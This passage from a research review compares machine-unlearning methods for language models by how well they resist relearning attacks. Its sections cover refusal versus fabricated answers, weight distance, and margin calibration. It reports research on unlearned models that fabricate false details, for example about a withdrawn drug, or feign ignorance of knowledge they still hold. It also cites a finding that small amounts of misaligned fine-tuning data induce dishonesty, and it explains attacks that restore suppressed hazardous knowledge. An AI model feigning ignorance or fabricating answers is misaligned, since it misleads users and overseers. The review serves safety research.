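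Refusal may also need less change in the weights than its distance suggests. A chat model already knows how to refuse, and earlier research cited in *Beyond forgetting* (Dang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) found that a single direction in a model's activations can represent refusal. Suppose that moving the activations one unit along this direction raises the log-odds of a refusal by 4, while moving them one unit toward Berlin raises the log-odds of Berlin by 1. Refusal then needs 3 units and Berlin needs 6.7, so refusal is nearer in activations even though it is further away in outputs.

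Refusal requires a smaller weight change than fabrication, and the difference grows with the number of forgotten facts. One change that sends every forgotten subject along the refusal direction can make the model refuse 400 questions, whereas inventing 400 answers requires it to learn many separate associations. LUNAR, a refusal method, redirects activations in roughly this way. Mekala and colleagues argued the opposite, but they did not compare weight distances.

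### Same answers, different weights

Output distance might matter less if unlearning reached the ideal answers, whatever its starting point. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) tested this case. They trained a 100-million-parameter model on a billion tokens of English and a billion of Korean, and treated Korean as the ability to remove. Their retrained reference model was trained on the English alone.

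Lee and colleagues then trained two *students* to copy the reference's output probabilities on text in both languages, which is called distillation. One student began with the original model's weights and the other with random weights. Both came to match the reference closely. They next trained both students and the reference on Korean for 500 steps, at several learning rates. The student that began with the original model's weights learned Korean quickly, while the one that began with random weights learned it about as slowly as the reference. The same happened in a second setting, in which the models had to lose multiplication and division but keep addition and subtraction.

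A model can therefore give the right answers on both the forget and retain sets and still be easy to retrain. Unlearning is usually judged by how close the model's outputs are to those of the retrained reference, but similar outputs do not guarantee similar vulnerability.

The experiment is weaker evidence that distance itself protects a model. The random student did start much further away, since its first predictions were meaningless. But it had also never learned Korean, so its resistance could come entirely from having nothing to recover.

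Developers could use this result by unlearning first and then distilling the unlearned model into a random student. Lee and colleagues tried it with gradient difference, RMU and a method called MaxEnt, which trains toward an even spread of probability. In every case, the student resisted relearning better than the unlearned model it had copied. But training a student from scratch is expensive, so they also tried starting from a partly damaged copy of the unlearned model:

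$$\theta_{\text{noised}} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_u + \alpha\beta N$$

N is random noise, β sets its scale, and α controls how much of the unlearned model remains. At α = 0 nothing changes, and at α = 1 with β = 1 the weights are fully random. The main experiments used β = 0.1, so the procedure mostly shrank the weights. For example, with α = 0.6, a weight of 0.50 and a noise value of 0.20 give a new weight of 0.4 × 0.50 + 0.06 × 0.20 = 0.212.

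Subtracting θ_u from both sides shows how far the noise moves the model:

$$\lVert \theta_{\text{noised}} - \theta_u \rVert = \alpha\,\lVert \beta N - \theta_u \rVert$$

For a given draw of noise, the weight distance is proportional to α. Varying α therefore comes close to varying this distance by a controlled amount, while the answers the student has to copy stay the same.

After adding noise, Lee and colleagues trained the damaged copy to imitate the unlearned model. They stopped when it reached 95% of that model's performance on the abilities it should keep, or after one pass through the data. They then measured robustness as

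$$\frac{P_{\text{noised}} - P_{\text{unlearned}}}{P_{\text{reference}} - P_{\text{unlearned}}}$$

where P is performance on the forgotten ability after a relearning attack. A value of 0 means no improvement over ordinary unlearning, and 1 means that the model resists as well as the retrained reference.

Robustness rose as α increased from 0.1 to 0.8. For Korean, an α of 0.2 was enough to slow relearning noticeably, but for arithmetic the improvement was meaningful only at 0.55 or above. A higher α added more noise, which took more computation to repair. For Korean, robustness grew roughly in proportion to the computation used, while for arithmetic the first additions of computation improved robustness the most. At its strongest, the method matched the retrained reference with 60% to 80% of the computation needed to train that reference. Changing β had much less effect than changing α.

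This curve is the best evidence that moving the weights further can make forgetting last, but it has an alternative explanation. Noise damages all the knowledge stored in the model, and the repair restores only what still appears in the unlearned model's outputs. This selective repair could explain the robustness. If it does, moving the weights equally far without damaging the hidden knowledge would not help.

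A more realistic test gave weaker results. Lee and colleagues applied the method to Gemma 2 2B and WMDP's hazardous knowledge, using shrinkage without random noise and setting α to 0.25. Relearning slowed, but scores on general knowledge were 4.88% lower on average, and some rival methods achieved a similar balance between the two. Lee and colleagues suspect that the cause was too little repair, because they distilled on only 0.015% as much text as the model was originally trained on.

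The noise experiments started from models unlearned with MaxEnt, so they don't show what would happen with fabricated answers. A student would presumably copy the fabrications. It would also copy any probability that the unlearned model still gave to the truth, so if that model gave Berlin 0.90 and Rantzau 0.05, a perfect student would do the same. Distillation can remove only knowledge that doesn't show up in the unlearned model's outputs. The arithmetic results are consistent with this, since RMU left the model solving 6.8% of the forgotten problems, compared with 1.3% for MaxEnt, and distillation helped RMU less.

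### Distance or direction?

Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) argued that moving an unlearned model further from the original in weight space makes the forgotten knowledge harder to recover. In *Distance Is Not Enough*, Chen, Hsieh and colleagues (2026) test this argument on TOFU with two Llama 3.2 models. They measured how much of the forgotten text they could extract before and after further training on retain data, forget data or both. The table gives the weight distance and the average rise in this extraction score, where a larger rise means more recovery.

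| Method | Distance, 1B model | Rise, 1B model | Distance, 3B model | Rise, 3B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.88 | 0.193 | 1.36 | 0.230 |
| Gradient difference | 0.57 | 0.198 | 0.94 | 0.267 |
| NPO | 0.75 | 0.122 | 1.51 | 0.106 |
| RMU | 0.77 | 0.420 | 1.49 | 0.284 |
| Selective pruning | 120.6 | 0.079 | 191.9 | 0.204 |
| Forget-retain pruning | 111.5 | 0.029 | 182.2 | 0.049 |

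NPO and RMU moved the weights almost equally far, but RMU regained 3.4 times as much as NPO on the smaller model and 2.7 times as much on the larger one. Pruning, which sets selected weights to zero, moved the weights more than a hundred times as far as NPO did, yet selective pruning regained nearly twice as much as NPO on the 3B model. Weight distance is therefore a poor guide to how these methods rank. Favoring methods that move the weights further can also favor ones that ruin the model, because random noise strong enough to ruin a model moves its weights a long way.

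Chen and colleagues propose that which weights change matters more than how far they move. Each weight multiplies one input, and its gradient is proportional to that input's activation. If the input is inactive on ordinary text, further training on ordinary text can't move the weight, so a change made there will last. The best weight to change is therefore one whose input is active on the forgotten content and inactive on everything else.

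To find such weights, they compare the activation x_j of each input on the two kinds of text:

$$F_{ij} = |W_{ij}|\,\frac{x_j^{f}}{x_j^{r}+\epsilon}, \qquad R_{ij} = |W_{ij}|\,\frac{x_j^{r}}{x_j^{f}+\epsilon}$$

W_ij is the original weight, f stands for forget-set text and r for retain-set text, and ε is a small number that prevents division by zero. A high F marks a weight that matters mostly for the forgotten content, and a high R marks one that matters mostly for the rest. With D for the squared change in every weight, their score, the *forget-retain alignment gap*, is

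$$\text{FRAG} = \cos(F, D) - \cos(R, D)$$

The cosines measure whether the changes fall on the same weights as F or R, regardless of their size. Suppose one weight's input has an activation of 2 on forget-set text and 0.5 on other text, and a second weight's input has the reverse. If the weights are equally large, F is 16 times as large for the first as for the second, so changing the first raises the score and changing the second lowers it.

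Across 30 working models attacked with both forget and retain data, the rank correlation with recovery was −0.78 for FRAG and −0.36 for weight distance, where a more negative value means better prediction. FRAG had an advantage because some of the models were made by forget-retain pruning, which Chen and colleagues designed on the same principle. Without those models, the correlation was still −0.74 for FRAG but only −0.10 for weight distance. On the 3B model alone, still excluding those models, the correlation for weight distance was +0.13, so models that had moved further recovered slightly more.

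FRAG is best at distinguishing pruned models from fine-tuned ones. On TOFU, pruned models scored between 0.39 and 3.74, and fine-tuned ones between 0.000 and 0.007. Among the fine-tuned methods in the table, RMU had the highest average FRAG score at both model sizes but also regained the most, although a higher score should predict less recovery. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that FRAG ranks fine-tuning methods only coarsely. Fabrication methods also use fine-tuning, so FRAG probably can't show whether one false answer is safer than another.

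Pruning for robustness also makes the model less useful. On the 1B model, forget-retain pruning lowered a general usefulness score to 0.38, compared with 0.60 for the retrained reference. A milder version scored 0.49, but its average recovery was twice as high, at 0.058 instead of 0.029.

How widely a change spreads through the model may also matter. *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) varied the learning rate while keeping the method and the original model the same. One of the methods it tested trains on random labels, which roughly resembles fabrication because the labels are false, though they are also meaningless. The researchers applied this method to Yi-6B in 100 successive unlearning requests, then retrained the model on the forget set. The original model's accuracy was 78.9% on the forget set and 65.5% on the retain set.

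| Learning rate | Forget set, after unlearning (%) | Forget set, after retraining (%) | Retain set, after retraining (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000003 | 0.4 | 80.5 | 65.3 |
| 0.000005 | 0.1 | 80.8 | 65.3 |
| 0.00003 | 0.0 | 4.3 | 2.8 |

The models in all three rows started at essentially the same output distance, and unlearning appeared essentially equally successful in each, but two recovered completely and the third hardly recovered at all. The strength of training can therefore outweigh any effect of output distance.

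Xu and colleagues explain the difference by *representational drift*, the amount by which a model's activations change. At each layer, they compared the activations before and after unlearning using two measures: the direction in which the activations vary most, and centred kernel alignment, a similarity score that equals 1 when two sets of activations have the same structure. In models that recovered, both measures stayed close to their original values or returned to them. In models that did not recover, the activations changed permanently across many layers. A small change near the output layer can ruin a model's answers but leave most of its internal structure intact, which would explain why a model can fully recover after its accuracy falls to 0.4%.

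However, large drift can reflect general damage rather than thorough forgetting. The model that failed to relearn the forget set had also lost nearly everything on the retain set. In every Yi-6B run with repeated requests where forgetting lasted, accuracy on the retain set also stayed below its original level. None of these runs removed only the forgotten content. Because the retraining used the forget set itself, the recoveries alone do not prove that the content survived.

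### Where the true answer ends up

In the example with Berlin and the refusal, the two copies started at different distances but finished with the same margin for Rantzau, ln(0.05/0.90) = −2.9. Yin, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Crossing the Margin Cliff*, found that this final position predicts recovery well. They applied 14 methods to Llama 3 models of three sizes on TOFU and measured the margin at the point in each answer where the model was least certain. They then subtracted the retrained reference's margin:

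$$\Delta = m_{\text{unlearned}} - m_{\text{reference}}$$

A positive Δ means that the true answer still ranks closer to first place than it does in a model that never learned it. Δ was positive for 41 of the 42 combinations of method and model size. The exception was gradient difference on the 8B model, whose general ability had collapsed.

Yin and colleagues call this pattern the *margin cliff* and attribute it to a balance between the two parts of the training loss. NPO pushes down the probability of a true answer, but this push weakens as the answer becomes less probable. The retain term does not weaken in the same way, and it partly supports the forgotten answers because the retain and forget questions share much of their wording. Training settles where the two effects balance, usually at a margin above the reference's.

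Part of their argument rests on a simple inequality. If the true answer has probability p, its strongest rival can have at most 1 − p, so

$$m \ge \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

For Rantzau at 0.05, the right-hand side is −2.94, just below the margin of −2.89. If the retain term keeps the average of the right-hand side above the reference's margin, the unlearned model's margin must also be above the reference's. Yin and colleagues confirmed this condition directly in 34 of the 42 cases. For several methods, including RMU, they have to assume it holds, because those methods' pressure on the true answer doesn't fade.

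The researchers tested recovery by training each model on 20 forgotten question-answer pairs and measuring the overlap between its answers and the true answers on other forgotten questions. The rank correlation between Δ and recovery was 0.91 for the 1B model, 0.89 for the 3B model and 0.78 for the 8B model. The ordinary correlations were lower, at 0.69, 0.65 and 0.45, so Δ predicted the order of the models better than the amount they recovered. Some of the overlap may also reflect the style of TOFU's answers, which the models could learn from the 20 examples.

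They also proved a limit on what an attacker can achieve with a given amount of training:

$$\Delta_{\text{after}} \le \Delta_{\text{before}} + \eta N G H + \tfrac{1}{2} L\,\eta^2 N H^2 + c$$

N is the number of training steps, and ηH is the largest change in the weights that one step can make. G measures how steeply the margin can change with the weights, L measures how quickly that steepness can change, and c is a small error term. The measured rises were 10 to 100 times smaller than this limit, so the limit is too loose to be a practical guarantee. But it does show what matters to an attacker, which is the final margin and how easily the weights can change it. The starting output distance does not appear in the limit. The limits for the two copies in the Berlin example would differ only if training had left one copy's margin more sensitive to changes in the weights.

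The result suggests pushing the margin lower. Yin and colleagues therefore added a short round of training, called Margin Calibration, with the loss

$$\frac{1}{\kappa}\ln\!\left(1 + e^{\kappa\,(m_\theta - m_{\text{reference}})}\right)$$

averaged over the tokens of the forgotten answers. With κ = 5, the pressure is almost constant while the margin is well above the reference's, however improbable the true answer has become, and it dies away once the margin is lower. After the attack with 20 examples, the average overlap with the truth fell from 0.41 to 0.18 on the 1B model, and it fell for all 14 methods.

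Much of this gain came with damage to the models. The average usefulness score on TOFU fell from 0.27 to 0.11 when the same evaluator scored both sets of models. RMU seemed to become one of the most robust methods, with an overlap of only 0.029 after the attack, but its usefulness had dropped to zero. The calibrated 1B models also overshot the reference's margin by an average of 30.8, which corresponds to a factor of more than ten trillion in relative probability. Such extreme suppression can reveal that the model once knew the answer. General knowledge held up better in the larger models, where it stayed within 0.03 of its previous level for 11 of the 14 methods.

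None of the 14 methods trains the model to give plausible false answers. For methods that do, a low margin may only mean that the model learned the false answer, such as "Berlin", well. A useful test would be whether the margin computed without the trained answer predicts relearning better than the ordinary margin.

### Changing the target within one method

Comparisons between methods mix the effect of a target with the effects of different losses. Dang and colleagues avoided this problem by keeping a representation method the same and changing only the direction in which it pushes the model's activations, along with how far it pushes them. For a forget-set text x, the loss is

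$$\lVert h_\theta(x) - (h_{\text{original}}(x) + c\,v) \rVert^2$$

where h gives the activations at one layer, v is a direction of length 1, and c sets how far the target lies along it. Before training, the model's activations are the original ones, so the loss is c² and the starting distance is exactly c. This is a distance in activations, not in output probabilities, and none of the targets is a false answer. Still, it is unusual to know the starting distance so precisely.

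Dang and colleagues tried a random direction and three directions for recognisable behaviours: truthfulness, positive sentiment and refusal. For Zephyr 7B, the distance was 14 for truthfulness, 18 for refusal and 23 for sentiment. They then attacked the unlearned models in several ways. The table gives accuracy on WMDP's biology questions, where the original model scored 63.9%, and on MMLU, a general-knowledge test.

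| | Random | Truthfulness | Refusal | Sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, before the attack (%) | 26.8 | 29.7 | 26.2 | 26.5 |
| Biology, after training on 5 biology texts (%) | 59.0 | 25.3 | 44.8 | 29.1 |
| MMLU, after training on 5 biology texts (%) | 57.5 | 47.4 | 57.6 | 56.3 |
| Biology, after training on 5 security texts (%) | 58.1 | 34.3 | 28.1 | 27.6 |
| MMLU, after training on 5 security texts (%) | 58.2 | 56.7 | 55.8 | 56.0 |
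| Biology, after removing the unlearning direction (%) | 62.8 | 62.8 | 62.5 | 63.8 |

After training on biology texts, the truthfulness model recovered none of the unlearned knowledge. If nearby targets were easier to reverse, it should have recovered the most of the three behavioural-direction models. But its general knowledge score also fell, from 54.9% to 47.4%, so the attack may have damaged the model instead of testing whether it retained the unlearned knowledge.

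Training on computer security texts did no such damage, and the order of recovery fits the hypothesis. The truthfulness model regained 13% of its lost accuracy in biology, the refusal model 5% and the sentiment model 3%. These differences are small, and with 1,273 questions, chance alone can move each score by a percentage point or more. Three targets are also too few to separate the effect of distance from that of direction. For example, the refusal model regained about half of its lost accuracy after training on five biology texts, while the sentiment model, only a little further away, regained 7%.

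None of the four models was secure. Training on more data fully restored the forgotten knowledge, as long as the texts came from the forget set or a related field. The attack in the last row, which removes the average difference between the unlearned and original models' activations, restored nearly everything, whatever the target. Someone who already has the original model has little need for this attack, but the result shows that a single shared direction can hide a whole field of knowledge and that removing the direction can reveal all of it at once. This may be why refusal is both easy to teach and easy to undo.

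### The same target is further from a well-learned fact

Output distance depends on how firmly the model learned the fact, as well as on the target. In the example, the model initially gave Rantzau a probability of 0.90 and Berlin 0.02. Had it learned the birthplace more firmly, those probabilities might have been 0.99 and 0.002. Reaching the same final probabilities would then take a shift of 9.1 instead of 6.7, even though the false answer is the same.

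Differences in how firmly the model learned each fact complicate comparisons between facts. A firmly learned fact is further from every substitute, which should make it harder to recover if the hypothesis is right. But it may also be harder to remove and easier to bring back, so recovery could increase with starting distance even if distance itself were protective.

Wu, Garov and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Learning-Time Encoding Shapes Unlearning in LLMs*, show how much unlearning can depend on the way a model first learned the facts. They fine-tuned models on facts about invented people, writing each fact either once or in three paraphrases. They then applied gradient ascent, or subtracted the weight changes that result from overtraining on the facts to be forgotten. They varied the strength of unlearning and measured how much other knowledge the model kept at each level of forgetting.

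Unlearning was harder when the models had learned the facts to be forgotten in several paraphrases, and easier when they had learned the other facts that way. Unlearning worked better overall when both kinds of fact had paraphrases than when neither did. Wu and colleagues had predicted this last result, reasoning that varied wording leads a model to store knowledge in a more organised form, which an unlearning method can target more easily.

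Removing single facts was also much harder when the training passages mixed facts to be forgotten with facts to be retained, such as a biography containing a birth date that must be removed and a career that should stay. It was easier when each fact had its own sentence, or when all the facts in a passage had to be removed. A false birthplace could therefore be equally improbable for two people and still require different amounts of collateral change, depending on how the training text presented them.

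These experiments measured how hard the facts were to remove, not how easily they came back, so they don't show whether firmly learned facts are more vulnerable after unlearning. They also used facts learned by fine-tuning, and in Deeb and Roger's tests such facts were easier to remove than facts from pretraining. But they show that a fair test of starting distance has to compare different targets for the same facts in the same original model.

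### A link without a direct test

None of these experiments varies only the output distance between the original model's answer and the training target, so the claim that a nearby falsehood is easier to reverse than a distant one is an inference. Yoon and colleagues' refusal-trained models recovered quickly, which counts against the claim because a refusal should be a distant target for a model that knows the answer. However, that experiment did not include fabrication.

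A direct test would use one model and one set of facts. For each fact, researchers would choose several false answers with different original probabilities, such as 0.05, 0.001 and 0.00001, and add a refusal as another target. They would train a separate copy toward each target with the same loss, and stop each copy when the true answer and the target reached set probabilities, which would be the same for every copy. They would need to record weight distance, FRAG and general ability at that point, because the more distant targets would probably take more training steps, and extra steps can damage a model.

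Every copy, along with a retrained reference, would then undergo the same relearning attack and the same 4-bit rounding. If recovery fell steadily as the false answers became less probable, and general ability stayed equal, output distance would have its own effect. If recovery instead tracked how much the weights changed, a developer could get the same protection by training differently toward a plausible answer. If training toward the refusal changed the weights less than training toward a nearby false town, a shared refusal direction would be a likely explanation.

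## False details about the forgotten subject and beyond it

A false answer can do harm even if nobody recovers the true one. The model that called Wilhelm Wattenbach Chancellor of Germany hid his real career but could mislead readers. For a living person, an invented detail such as a conviction or illness could be worse than the fact it replaced. It would also add to what the model says about someone who asked for erasure because they wanted it to say less.

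Fabricated details about a medicine can endanger the reader. *Unlearners Can Lie* (Gu, Du and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of Vioxx, a painkiller that its maker withdrew because of severe cardiovascular risks. After RMU was used to make a model forget the drug, the model wrote a fabricated description of it, and after NPO it repeated meaningless tokens. A patient can see that the repeated tokens are useless, but nothing in a fluent description shows that it is false. An answer of "I don't know" at least sends the patient to a better source.

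### Invention, spurious ignorance and inconsistency

Gu and colleagues consider an answer about forgotten content dishonest if the model confidently reproduces the content, invents a substitute, or admits ignorance once and then drops the admission when asked again. Fabrication methods fail by this definition even when they work as intended, so Gu and colleagues rule them out without testing any. They tested suppression, refusal and representation methods on hazardous biology, mostly with Zephyr 7B.

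The original model refused 1.9% of about 1,200 open questions on the forgotten material, and the RMU model refused 1.4%. RMU had therefore removed much of the knowledge without making the model more likely to refuse. Models trained with representation or suppression methods rarely refused, even when the prompt told them to decline if unsure. These rates don't show how often the models invented answers, because an answer that isn't a refusal may be false, garbled or correct.

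Fine-tuning a second model on refusals trained it to respond as if it lacked knowledge that it still had. It declined 15% of open questions, up from 6%, but still answered 70.7% of multiple-choice questions correctly, compared with 71.1% before.

Gu and colleagues found a different kind of spurious ignorance when they added "I don't know" as a fifth option to multiple-choice questions. The NPO version of the second model chose it 71.0% of the time. When they replaced its text with "I like the weather in California", the model still chose it 71.1% of the time, because it preferred the last option regardless of its text. When they shuffled the options on Zephyr, NPO models picked "I don't know" 19% of the time, close to the 20% expected by chance.

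The researchers measured consistency by following each refusal with "Are you really sure you don't know the answer to this question?" One model that had undergone RMU and then fine-tuning on refusals refused 63% of questions at first, but was scored as refusing both times on only 26% of all questions. The drop overstates how readily the model would invent an answer, because a plain "no" to the follow-up counts as giving up the refusal even though it states no false fact. Small changes in a question's layout also affected refusals more after RMU. Across several layouts, the standard deviation in how often the model chose "I don't know" rose from 1.1 to 12.1 percentage points.

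### The cost in retained knowledge

False details can also spread to subjects that the developer wanted to leave alone. Ye and colleagues measured this with RWKU+, an extension of the RWKU benchmark that covers the same 200 public figures. They applied seven methods to Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B and compared them by *Retain Cost*:

$$C_r = \frac{\Delta_r}{\Delta_f}$$

Here Δ_r is the accuracy lost on knowledge the model should keep, and Δ_f is the accuracy lost on the forgotten people. A Retain Cost of 0.5 means that the model loses half a point of accuracy on retained knowledge for every point it loses on the forgotten people. Counterfactual fine-tuning, which simply trains on false passages, lowered Llama's accuracy on the forgotten people from 0.923 to 0.624 and on retained knowledge from 0.921 to 0.532. Its Retain Cost is 0.389/0.299 = 1.30, so the model lost more accuracy on retained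 knowledge than on the people it was meant to forget.

| Method | Type | Forgotten accuracy lost, Llama | Retained accuracy lost, Llama | Retain Cost, Llama | Retain Cost, Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | Suppression | 0.455 | 0.128 | 0.28 | 0.45 |
| NPO | Suppression | 0.572 | 0.189 | 0.33 | 0.51 |
| Refusal tuning | Refusal | 0.406 | 0.179 | 0.44 | 0.50 |
| DPO toward a refusal | Refusal | 0.477 | 0.255 | 0.54 | 0.58 |
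| AltPO | Fabrication | 0.643 | 0.394 | 0.61 | 0.71 |
| DPO toward false passages | Fabrication | 0.555 | 0.511 | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| Counterfactual fine-tuning | Fabrication | 0.299 | 0.389 | 1.30 | 1.60 |

On both models, all three fabrication methods lost more retained accuracy per unit of forgetting than the other four methods. This ratio can mislead when methods forget different amounts, as when AltPO forgot far more on Llama than refusal tuning did, because the damage may not grow in proportion to forgetting. On Mistral, however, four methods forgot nearly the same amount, between 0.499 and 0.535. Of these, gradient ascent and refusal tuning lost 0.241 and 0.250 of retained accuracy, while AltPO lost 0.370 and DPO toward false passages lost 0.454. The extra damage from fabrication is therefore not an artefact of the ratio.

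The two DPO versions give the best evidence that the false text itself does damage. Both use the same loss function and reject the same answer, the original model's description of the person. They differ only in the preferred reply, which is a refusal in one and a fabricated passage in the other. On Llama, retained accuracy fell twice as much with the fabricated passages as with the refusals. Part of this difference may come from length, since a passage gives the model much more text to learn than a short refusal.

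These results conflict with those of Sun and colleagues, who found that WHP+ did little harm to related subjects but tested only ten people.

### Falsehoods that contradict each other

Ye and colleagues give two explanations for the damage. One is *knowledge conflict*, meaning that the false passages contradict each other. Some contradictions are open, as when the novelist Stephen King is born in Beijing in one passage and in Tokyo in another. Others are only implied, as when someone changes the identities of King's father and grandfather independently, which may produce an impossible family.

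Each training example has a gradient, which gives the direction in which changing the weights would raise the loss fastest, and training moves the weights the opposite way. To see whether two passages x and x′ pull the model in compatible directions, Ye and colleagues calculated the cosine similarity of their gradients:

$$\cos(g, g') = \frac{g \cdot g'}{\lVert g \rVert\,\lVert g' \rVert}$$

The result is 1 if the gradients point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite.

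A made-up example with three towns shows when false birthplaces start to conflict. Suppose the model gives Rantzau a probability of 0.90 and Berlin and Vienna 0.05 each. For the logits of Rantzau, Berlin and Vienna, a passage that names Berlin as the birthplace has the gradient (0.90, −0.95, 0.05), and one that names Vienna has (0.90, 0.05, −0.95). The cosine similarity of these gradients is 0.42, because both passages lower Rantzau's probability. Once Rantzau has fallen to 0.02 and the other towns have 0.49 each, the similarity is almost −1. From then on, each passage mostly undoes the other's update, and the weights keep changing without any further forgetting.

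Ye and colleagues measured the similarity between passages' gradients on Llama after 100 steps of training on fabricated text. Fewer than 10% of pairs of true passages had opposing gradients, compared with nearly half of the pairs of fabricated ones. This contrast may be somewhat exaggerated because the model had just trained on falsehoods, so the gradients of true passages may have been similar partly because they all moved the model back toward the same facts.

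They then built a set of false passages that did not contradict one another. A language model listed a person's attributes, such as birthplace, education and family, and replaced them with a consistent false profile, so that if the birthplace was Beijing, the country was China. The model wrote 500 passages from that profile, and a text search rejected any that departed from it. The average similarity rose to 0.694, and opposing pairs almost disappeared. Much of this is expected, since passages that repeat the same few facts will push the weights in similar directions.

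The practical benefit was smaller. The table shows counterfactual fine-tuning on Llama with different shares of consistent passages. The last column gives Retain Cost, calculated from the original accuracies in the main experiment.

| Consistent passages | Accuracy on forgotten people | Accuracy on retained knowledge | Retain Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.488 | 0.572 | 0.80 |
| 25% | 0.479 | 0.562 | 0.81 |
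| 50% | 0.502 | 0.577 | 0.82 |
| 75% | 0.525 | 0.616 | 0.77 |
| 90% | 0.509 | 0.634 | 0.69 |
| 100% | 0.376 | 0.566 | 0.65 |

Entirely consistent data improved forgetting but left retained accuracy at about 0.57, far below the original 0.921. The score on TriviaQA, a general question-answering test, fell from 0.475 to 0.441. Contradictions therefore can't explain most of the lost knowledge.

Ye and colleagues conclude that even a small share of conflicting passages spoils the result, because forgetting improved sharply only when all the passages were consistent. But their measure of cost improved gradually, and 90% consistent data did nearly as well as fully consistent data. The training settings also seem to matter more than the contradictions. Counterfactual fine-tuning on inconsistent passages had a cost of 1.30 in the main experiment but 0.80 here, while making the passages consistent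 lowered it only from 0.80 to 0.65.

AltPO is also hard to reconcile with this explanation. It deliberately trains on several incompatible answers to each question, yet it has the lowest Retain Cost of the three fabrication methods. Its direct training against the true answer may make up for the conflict, since it achieves more forgetting with the same amount of damage.

### Inventions on unrelated subjects

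The other explanation is *hallucination spillover*. Ye and colleagues argue that, much as refusal training can spread to harmless questions, training on falsehoods can make a model invent answers that have nothing to do with the forgotten people. They define spillover as a rise in the probability of a wrong answer on an unrelated subject:

$$P(f_\theta(q) \neq a^*) > P(f_{\theta_0}(q) \neq a^*)$$

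Here f_θ₀ is the original model, f_θ is the unlearned one, and a* is the correct answer to an unrelated question q.

They tested this on HaluEval, a large collection of general user queries with ChatGPT responses in which people have marked the fabrications. They used it to calculate each model's rate of non-hallucination, R, then divided the fall in R by the amount of forgetting to get the *Hallucination Cost*. A negative value means that R rose.

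| Method | Change in R, Llama (from 0.708) | Change in R, Mistral (from 0.819) | Hallucination Cost, Llama | Hallucination Cost, Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | −0.051 | −0.047 | 0.11 | 0.09 |
| NPO | −0.046 | −0.024 | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| Refusal tuning | +0.143 | −0.055 | −0.35 | 0.11 |
| DPO toward a refusal | +0.210 | −0.104 | −0.44 | 0.43 |
| AltPO | −0.254 | −0.253 | 0.40 | 0.49 |
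| DPO toward false passages | −0.259 | −0.484 | 0.47 | 0.97 |
| Counterfactual fine-tuning | −0.326 | −0.113 | 1.09 | 0.77 |

For Llama, Ye and colleagues report costs of 1.235 for counterfactual fine-tuning and 0.499 for DPO toward false passages. The table instead gives 1.09 and 0.47, calculated from their own figures for R and forgetting. The correction doesn't change the order of the methods.

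On both models, the fabrication methods lowered R the most relative to how much they made the model forget. The refusal methods' apparent gains on Llama are probably not real improvements. Ye and colleagues attribute them to over-refusal, since a model that declines to answer can do well under HaluEval's scoring. On Mistral, where neither refusal method raised R, DPO toward false passages still lowered it by 0.380 more than DPO toward a refusal did. Counterfactual fine-tuning looks bad on Mistral mainly because it made the model forget so little. In absolute terms, it lowered R by 0.113, about as much as DPO toward a refusal did.

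These figures show that the models became less reliable, but not that they became generally more prone to fabricate. The definition counts every wrong answer, including those given because the model has lost the fact. Researchers would have to sort answers to unrelated questions into correct, false, garbled and refused ones to find out whether fabrication had increased. Ye and colleagues don't report HaluEval results for their consistent passages, so it is unknown whether better data reduces spillover.

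### A habit of inventing, or interference between facts?

Research on ordinary fine-tuning suggests another cause. *Stick to What You Know* (2026) summarises several controlled experiments in which training a model on facts that were new to it, even true ones, made it hallucinate more in short answers, in long texts and after training on instructions.

In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) sorted factual questions by whether a model always or never answered them correctly. They trained the model on 8,000 of each kind, then tested it on other facts it had known before this training. For Qwen 2.5 1.5B, accuracy on those facts peaked at 93%, then fell by about 15 points as the model learned the new facts. Without new facts in the training data, accuracy stayed at about 96%.

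Kaplan and colleagues considered three explanations. The model might learn to answer even when it lacks the fact, it might run out of room for facts, or new facts might interfere with stored facts about similar things. To test these explanations, they trained models to locate invented places in real countries. Some places had city-like names, such as "Bergadena", while others had random codes, such as "Loc_fcfb42". The city-like names made the model give wrong answers about real cities, and the harm grew sharply with the number of new facts. The codes caused almost no forgetting, even with a million new facts. Under the first two explanations, the names and codes should have done similar harm, so the researchers conclude that interference between similar facts is a main driver.

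False biographies would be especially prone to interference, because they link ordinary names to ordinary towns. But the model could also learn a habit of inventing. *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally* (2025) reports that dishonest behaviour appeared when as little as 1% of the fine-tuning examples were misaligned. That research concerned deception more than mistaken facts, but it shows that a small amount of bad training text can change how a model behaves on other tasks.

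The results of Kaplan and colleagues are also hard to apply directly to unlearning. When they trained only the attention modules, the model learned just 1% of the new facts and kept 93% accuracy on the old ones. Ye and colleagues also changed only parts of the attention modules, by adding small matrices, yet their models lost a great deal of the knowledge they were meant to keep. They trained on many passages about the same person, which may have been enough to overcome the protection from training only attention modules.

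A direct comparison would train one copy of a model on falsehoods and another on the same number of facts that were new to it, with equally familiar names in both sets. If both copies gave invented answers about unrelated subjects equally often, the harm would come from learning new information. If the copy trained on falsehoods did so more often, Ye and colleagues would have better evidence for a habit of fabrication.

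### Where the damage falls

General benchmarks can miss damage confined to a few subjects. *Probing Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs* (Ko, Just and colleagues, 2025) describes an automatic search for such damage. It defines a *knowledge hole* as a valid, harmless question whose answer isn't in the forget set, and which the original model answers well but the unlearned model answers badly.

They first searched by taking keywords from the harmful text and having a language model write harmless questions around them. If the text explained how to mix two substances into a bomb, a question might be about mixing ingredients in cooking. They then trained another model with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for success, to write valid and varied questions that the unlearned model would answer badly. A language model graded all the answers from 1 to 10.

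The first three methods below were meant to remove harmful replies from Mistral 7B, and RMU was meant to remove hazardous biology knowledge from Zephyr 7B. The middle columns give the percentage of answers with the lowest grade, which usually means the answer was gibberish or unfinished.

| Method | Questions from keywords (%) | Questions found by the search (%) | MMLU, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
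| LLMU | 38.5 | 89.4 | 0.535, 0.512 |
| Gradient ascent with a retain term | 75.2 | 89.4 | 0.535, 0.516 |
| NPO with a retain term | 31.7 | 82.3 | 0.535, 0.536 |
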